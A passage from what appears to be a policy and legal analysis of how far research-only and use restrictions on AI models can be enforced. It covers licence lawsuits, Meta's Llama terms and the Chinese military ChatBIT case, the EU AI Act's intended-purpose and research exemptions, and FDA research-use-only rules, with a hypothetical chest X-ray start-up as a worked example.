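As of March 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no maker that had sued to enforce limits on the use of its model. Stable Diffusion's maker, for example, brought no case against people who used the model to make sexual images of real people without their consent, though its licence forbids harassing and exploiting others. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that offered such images, but under California's unfair competition law rather than the model's licence.

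A maker may have sued since then, but in May 2025 McDuff and colleagues were still describing behavioural-use clauses as untested in court.

The nearest comparison is a dispute over a data licence. The legal publisher Fastcase sued an AI company, Alexi, on 26 November 2025 over a licence they had agreed in 2021. According to Law360's *Legal Publisher Says AI Firm Made Improper Use Of Database*, Fastcase says it gave Alexi access for internal research only, so that Alexi's lawyers could prepare memoranda for clients. Alexi allegedly breached the licence by using the data to train and run a public research product, according to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025). Alexi denied wrongdoing. When Alexi asked for emergency relief, the court called the harm Alexi feared "too speculative", Proskauer reports.

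Even if Fastcase wins, the result would be of limited use to the maker of an open-weight model. Fastcase negotiated with one known company and defined the permitted purpose in advance. It can also argue that Alexi became a direct competitor, which is a much clearer harm than any Meta suffers when somebody deploys ImageBind.

Large AI companies have another reason to stay out of court. They trained many of their models on other people's websites, often against those sites' terms, so a ruling that such terms are binding could be used against them. *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms Inc*, a class action from March 2026, shows the risk.

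The plaintiffs in *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms Inc* accuse Meta of training its models on works with Creative Commons licences and ignoring the conditions, which included limits on commercial use. Meta released ImageBind under a Creative Commons licence too. It could enforce that licence while defending this case, since the issues aren't identical, but its lawyers would probably prefer not to argue both sides.

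None of these disputes concerns a research-only model for images and text.

Makers might respond by adding more terms in the hope that one will be enforceable. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses penalising companies for accumulating unenforceable terms. Adding terms could become riskier if lawmakers take up that idea.

### Enforcement without a court

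Chae and colleagues suggest user reports and removals as alternatives to lawsuits. They also propose that hosting sites give well-documented models safety badges and better placement in search results.

Relying on this kind of pressure is a retreat from the original case for behavioural-use licences. The proposal behind them, quoted by Dodds (2022) in *Behavioural use licensing won't fix the negative impacts of AI*, called for "legally enforceable" conditions because ethical guidelines were "not easily enforceable". In *Open RAIL-M Unclear*, Mitchell (2023) raised early doubts about that aim, wondering from the wording of one popular licence how far its drafters meant to pursue unethical users and how far they were expressing concern.

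Reputation had some effect on Cursor. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that within days of the discovery, co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start. But Cursor only had to give credit, which was easy. Nabla would have had to give up or rebuild its main product to follow OpenAI's advice about Whisper strictly, and it kept growing after the Associated Press story. Bad publicity seems more likely to make a company add a sentence to its website than withdraw a product that customers like.

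Informal pressure also mostly affects people who already care about the rules. Henderson and Lemley warn that unenforceable terms can deter honest researchers without stopping anyone else. They cite the policy for Meta's Llama 3.2, which bans enabling disabled functions, as the Chameleon licence does, and makes no exception for researchers testing the model.

### Llama and the Chinese military

The most prominent breach of a model maker's terms involved a text model, Meta's Llama. On 1 November 2024, Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* reported that institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a tool on it. According to a longer copy of the story in the Ghanaian Times, six researchers had described the tool, ChatBIT, in a paper that June. They had added their own parameters to a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

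GZERO Media's *Meta’s AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* reports that the researchers wrote that ChatBIT could help with intelligence analysis, strategic planning and command decisions. Llama's acceptable use policy forbids military uses and espionage. The researchers' paper is evidence that the tool was developed for military purposes, but not that any army unit used it.

Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta's AI Technology for Military Purposes* quotes Meta as calling any use by the Chinese military "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta had few other options, because the researchers already had the weights and it would have struggled to enforce an American company's terms against a Chinese military institute. Identifying the model was easy because the researchers had named it themselves. The public learned of the breach about five months after the paper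 appeared, from journalists who had read it rather than from a tracking tool.

Within days, Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was opening Llama to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. One contractor, Scale AI, was adapting Llama for tasks such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities", according to Fortune (2024). Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* reports that Meta gave similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

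Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* describes this as a shift away from Meta's own policy. Meta seems to have exempted particular governments but kept the general ban, because RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, still described the policy in July 2025 as prohibiting military applications. RSIS added that enforcement "remains a challenge".

A licensor can permit one user and refuse another, so the exception doesn't excuse the Chinese researchers. But it suggests that the ban was never mainly about whether Llama was good enough for military work. If Meta had thought the model too unreliable to plan operations, that concern would have applied to Scale AI as well.

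### Limits that makers lifted

Makers also lift limits when nobody has breached them, or when they decide a limit no longer suits them. So anyone judging a possible breach has to check which version of the model the deployer has and which terms came with it.

In July 2023, four months after its takedown request to GitHub, Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allows most commercial use. The original LLaMA was still limited to research, so a company that put it in a product would still have breached its terms. The Llama 2 licence barred people from using the model's output to improve other language models. Meta dropped this rule for Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Henderson and Lemley note, but required developers to put "Llama" at the start of a derivative's name.

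Researchers' complaints can also get a term removed. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, once warned users that if they knowingly infringed somebody's rights and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You". Midjourney removed the threat after researchers testing whether such models reproduce copyrighted pictures objected that it would discourage their work.

McDuff and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion's makers first released it with behavioural-use restrictions, then switched to an open-source licence and later brought restrictions back. Someone who downloaded a version under the open-source licence could reasonably argue that the licence still covers that copy.

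A company that wants to use a restricted model can ask the maker for permission. If the maker agrees, both sides should record the model version, the permitted use and any tests the maker requires, because a later reader of the public model card will see only the original ban.

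## How regulators treat a research-only statement

Public law binds companies whether or not they agreed to a maker's terms, so it can sometimes support a limit that the maker couldn't enforce through a licence. Regulators consider the maker's statement when they decide what a product is for, but they also consider the advertising. When another company sells the model for a new purpose, they look at that company's claims instead.

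### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places most of its duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, promotional material, statements and technical documentation.

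The EU AI Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside that purpose that the provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour. For example, someone might show a skin mole to an assistant made for identifying garden plants. Such misuse doesn't normally make a system high-risk, but the provider of a system that is already high-risk has to plan for it when managing risks.

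The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. Banning a use in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote it. Providers have to describe limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all their materials.

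The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and says it "may set a high bar". For example, many providers advertise their products for recruitment, and one sentence in their terms may not undo that.

Under this approach, Salesforce's standard notice would give little protection to a company that attached it to a general-purpose product, because the notice doesn't exclude any uses. ImageBind's card has a clear exclusion, but Meta's launch post suggested products, and the ImageBind paper mentioned healthcare. A company that was equally inconsistent about a finished product could lose the benefit of its exclusion. Free-text camera search is a harder case, because a customer can type "angry person" as easily as "lost passport", and emotion recognition is on the high-risk list.

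The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they describe how the Commission thinks national authorities should read a disclaimer, so a provider would be unwise to ignore them.

### The high-risk list

A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act because its use is listed in Annex III, or because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples of the listed uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, assessing credit and identifying people remotely from biometric data. Most high-risk medical software qualifies as a regulated product or safety component.

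The Act's high-risk list doesn't match the exclusions on model cards. OpenAI currently excludes every deployed use of CLIP, but searching station footage for a lost passport isn't on the list. Searching for a man in a red coat probably isn't either, because a coat isn't biometric data, although a guard could use the search to follow a stranger. Searching for the man's face would be treated differently because it would use biometric data. A maker worried about tracking therefore can't assume that the Act covers every kind of tracking its model card excludes.

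### The research exemptions

The EU AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A hospital trial that affects patients therefore isn't exempt under Article 2(8) just because the hospital calls it research.

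A similar exception applies to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The definition of these models, quoted by Open Future (2025), excludes those used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market".

A research-only statement can support a claim to these exemptions, but it isn't conclusive. The Act's recitals (its explanatory introduction) count a direct download as one way of putting a model on the market, and a free product can still be part of a commercial activity. A university that posts weights so that others can check a paper has a good case for the exemption, and a stronger one than a company that posts weights with the same notice while promoting them to app developers.

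The exemptions also don't pass to the next user. If a start-up turns an exempt research model into a product, the product has to meet the ordinary rules.

### What applies in December 2026

In summer 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for regulated products. The table shows the position in December 2026.

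| Rules | Do they apply yet? | What a research-only statement does |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and research exemptions | Yes, since February 2025 | Supports an exemption if the facts agree |
| Banned practices | Yes, most since February 2025 | Very little |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Yes, since August 2025; August 2027 for models already on the market by then | May support the prototyping exception |
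| High-risk duties for uses in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 | Helps define the intended purpose |
| High-risk duties for regulated products | From 2 August 2028 | Helps define the intended purpose |
| EU medical device law | Yes, since May 2021 | Helps the model's maker, not a company that sells it for medical use |

The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks it by supplying a system intended for this or, even without that intention, one that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material without significant technical modification and lacks reasonable safeguards. The recitals list "usage restrictions" among the possible safeguards, alongside data cleaning, trained refusals and output filters. A research-only statement on a model card would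 therefore count towards the safeguards, but the provider also needs technical measures.

Under the amended Act, a high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before its postponed duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. According to the recitals, if one unit is sold before the duties begin, later units of the same model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless.

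### Who becomes responsible when the purpose changes

Under Article 25 of the Act, a distributor, deployer or anyone else who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, with all the provider's duties. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, warns that companies need to anticipate when a modification will have this effect, and that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems can be hard to determine. These duties have been postponed and do not yet apply.

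Many research prototypes are only weights and code. The recitals treat a model as a component of an AI system rather than a system, so there may be no earlier system whose purpose could change. The result is usually the same, because a company that builds a system from the weights and sells it under its own name is the provider.

The original maker benefits most from the exception in Article 25(2) (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*). When responsibility moves to a new provider, the original maker normally has to hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. A maker who has "clearly specified" that the system must not become a high-risk system is exempt from these duties. The omnibus also lets authorities fine makers who breach the duty to cooperate, so the exception now protects makers from those fines too.

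A "for research only" statement may not be clear enough, because it doesn't mention high-risk systems. The model's maker could add, "Do not turn this model, or any system containing it, into a high-risk AI system as defined in the EU AI Act."

Unfortunately, the exception lets the people who know most about how a prototype fails refuse to explain this to the company that now has to make the prototype safe. But without the exception, a university laboratory could have to give documents and testing access to any company that ignored its warning.

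Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a component for it. Suppliers who publish a component under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A research-only licence isn't open source in this sense, so a maker who forbids commercial use could be worse off under this rule than one who allows any use. It would be strange to call the maker a supplier when a company takes the model in breach of its licence, but the article doesn't address that case.

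### Llama 3.2 and the exclusion of EU users

Some makers limit where people may use a model rather than what they may use it for. In September 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2, which included multimodal models. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants "worldwide" rights, but it incorporates by reference a separate *Use Policy* that withholds rights to the multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Somebody who read only the licence would miss this exclusion. Durner reports in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that Meta's Hugging Face pages for the models also blocked access from the EU.

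The exclusion doesn't apply to end users of a product that contains the models. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that a company based outside the EU may sell such products inside it, and may have staff in its EU offices work on them. A London company could therefore build a receipt reader on Llama 3.2 and sell it in Paris, but a Paris company would have no licence to build it. Meta has kept the restriction for the multimodal models in Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

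The duties on general-purpose models include documenting the model and having a copyright policy. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who has these duties when a model reaches the EU inside someone else's product. As the law firm Freshfields summarises them, the model's original maker is generally still its provider, even if the company that built the product got the model outside the EU. But if the maker has clearly excluded use in the EU, the company that built the product becomes the model's provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the exclusion has to cover integration into systems intended for the EU market as well as distribution of the model itself.

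Meta's restriction doesn't seem to meet that test, because Meta expressly allows products containing the models to enter the EU. The restriction keeps European developers from using the models directly, but Meta probably remains responsible for the models as a provider. A maker who wants to pass on that responsibility would also have to forbid the London company from selling in Paris. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and a court could take a different view.

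A purpose limit such as "research only" doesn't mention the EU, so makers can't count on it to work as a territorial exclusion. It can also make them ineligible for the EU AI Act's exemption from some paperwork for providers of open-source general-purpose models, because the Commission doesn't count a licence as open source if it allows only research or non-commercial use.

These duties don't apply to many research prototypes anyway. As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. CLIP only outputs scores, so it would fail the second part at any size.

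### "Research use only" in American medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, and its concept of "intended use" is much like "intended purpose" in the EU. The FDA's regulation defines intended use as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. Officials can infer that intent from what the company says, how it designed the product and how it distributes it. The evidence includes sales brochures and customer lists as well as any disclaimer.

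Since 2021, the regulation has stated that a company's knowledge that doctors use its device in a new way isn't enough on its own to show that the company intends that use. This protection applies to devices that are already authorised, or exempt from the usual premarket notice, so it wouldn't directly help the maker of an unauthorised model.

The FDA has decades of experience with a label very like the one on research prototypes. Makers of in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood) can sell a product that is still in the laboratory research phase without the usual authorisation. They can't present it as an effective diagnostic test, and they must label it "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures."

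A research-only label doesn't protect a company whose dealings with customers contradict it. In June 2010 the FDA wrote to Illumina about a DNA-reading chip that the company sold with a properly worded research-only label. The FDA objected that Illumina was knowingly supplying the chip to 23andMe and deCODE Genetics for clinical use, without clearance or approval.

In a 2011 draft, the FDA proposed that makers shouldn't sell research-only products to laboratories they knew were using them for diagnosis. The proposal was controversial, and the FDA dropped it in its final 2013 guidance, *Distribution of In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only or Investigational Use Only*. It now considers all the circumstances together. Advertising a product for diagnosis counts against a research-only label, as does helping a clinical laboratory validate the product for patients.

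Patients can depend on a product that is still labeled research-only, with little FDA oversight, because laboratories can use such products in tests that they design and run themselves. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to regulate those tests as medical devices, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025 and the FDA withdrew it that September. Laboratories still have to validate their tests under a separate law.

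The FDA's rule on research-only labels is for tests on samples, so it doesn't govern an X-ray model. For imaging software, the FDA applies the general definition of a medical device. In 2016 Congress removed some software that supports doctors' decisions from that definition, but not software that analyses medical images. The FDA's January 2026 revision of its guidance on decision-support software can't change that law.

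### A chest X-ray model sold to clinics

Suppose a start-up downloads LLaVA-Rad, trains it further on its own X-rays and sells it to clinics in France and Ohio as a tool for drafting reports. Microsoft Research's model card restricts the model to research, so the start-up may have a licensing problem, but regulators would ask different questions.

In France, the start-up is selling software that informs diagnosis, so it is the manufacturer of a medical device. Under rules already in force, it needs clinical evidence and an assessment by an approved outside body (a "notified body") before it can sell. Because the product needs this outside assessment, it will also count as a high-risk AI system, with duties from August 2028. The omnibus makes the AI requirements part of the medical assessment, so the start-up won't need a second one.

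If the start-up lawfully begins selling in 2027, the high-risk duties won't apply until it changes the design significantly. It would still have to follow medical device law throughout.

If the start-up sells the model to clinics, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and responsible for the product, even if it leaves the model unchanged. A separate test determines whether a company becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the threshold as a third of the original training compute, which few small companies would reach. Microsoft Research trained LLaVA-Rad in a day on eight A100 processors, which can do at most about 2 × 10²⁰ operations in that time. The underlying language model has 7 billion parameters and took about 8 × 10²² operations to train, so even repeating the full day of training would use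 less than 1% of the threshold amount.

In Ohio, the start-up is again the manufacturer, and it probably needs FDA authorisation before its first sale. If no similar authorised product exists, it may have to ask the FDA to create a new category for its product. Printing "research use only" on the product wouldn't help while the start-up trains clinic staff and connects the software to patient records.

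| | In France | In Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No duty to assess the start-up's product; may have to cooperate from August 2028 if its exclusion is unclear | No duty to get the start-up's product authorised, unless it takes part in the clinical sale |
| Start-up | Medical device assessment now; AI Act duties from August 2028, unless the grace period applies | FDA authorisation before sale |
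| Clinic | From August 2028, follow the instructions and have competent staff oversee the system | Ordinary professional duties to its patients |

The original notice helps Microsoft in both places. It is evidence that the company didn't intend the model for clinics, and it probably means Microsoft doesn't have to cooperate with the start-up under the AI Act, because it rules out use as a medical device. But Microsoft also writes on the card that users bear "sole responsibility" for the model, "including incorporation into any product used for clinical purposes". The phrase about clinical products is presumably meant to limit liability, but it suggests that Microsoft expects such products, and the start-up could cite it to argue that the exclusion isn't clear. Microsoft would be safer without that phrase.

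The notice gives the start-up no defence. If a patient sued, it could even hurt the start-up's case by showing that the start-up had been warned. The more useful part is Microsoft's advice to test the model on the population where it will be used. Microsoft trained the model's report-writing part on English reports for patients in Boston, so French clinics need evidence from French patients and French reports.

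The notice could also lead the start-up to choose a different model. Regulators will ask for documentation of how the start-up developed and tested its product, and Microsoft doesn't have to supply what is missing from the public files. The assessment could cost much less with a model whose maker is willing to cooperate. Steering developers to other models may be the most effective way a research-only statement limits clinical use, and it doesn't require Microsoft to know about the start-up.

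### How much to rely on this kind of law

The argument for relying on public law is strongest in medicine. A device regulator can demand evidence before a sale without holding copyright in the weights or having a contract with the start-up. It can also act against a company that downloaded a copy from a third party and never saw the model card. The duties fall on the company that chose the clinical use and earns money from it, which seems fairer than asking a research group to supervise every user. A model's maker who discovers an unauthorised clinical product can report it to the regulator, which costs far less than a lawsuit.

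The main objection is that the law takes effect late. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems are still one to two years away, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. Even where rules already apply, a regulator may not hear about a product until it is in use.

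Regulators also rarely deal with the original release. Chae and colleagues point out that disclosure rules in the EU and California mainly target frontier models, with thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ training operations respectively. This slightly overstates the case for the EU, where lighter duties begin at about 10²³, but it holds for most research prototypes. Training the language model inside LLaVA-Rad took about 1/120 of the computation set as the EU's frontier threshold. Nobody in government is likely to check whether its model card is clear, or whether a copy on another page still has the warning.

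Outside regulated fields, there may be no authority to contact. A company that puts ImageBind in a photo archive, against Meta's wishes, isn't selling a medical device or doing anything on the high-risk list. European data protection authorities could object to how it handles people's pictures, but they would be enforcing privacy law, so Meta's exclusion would hardly matter.
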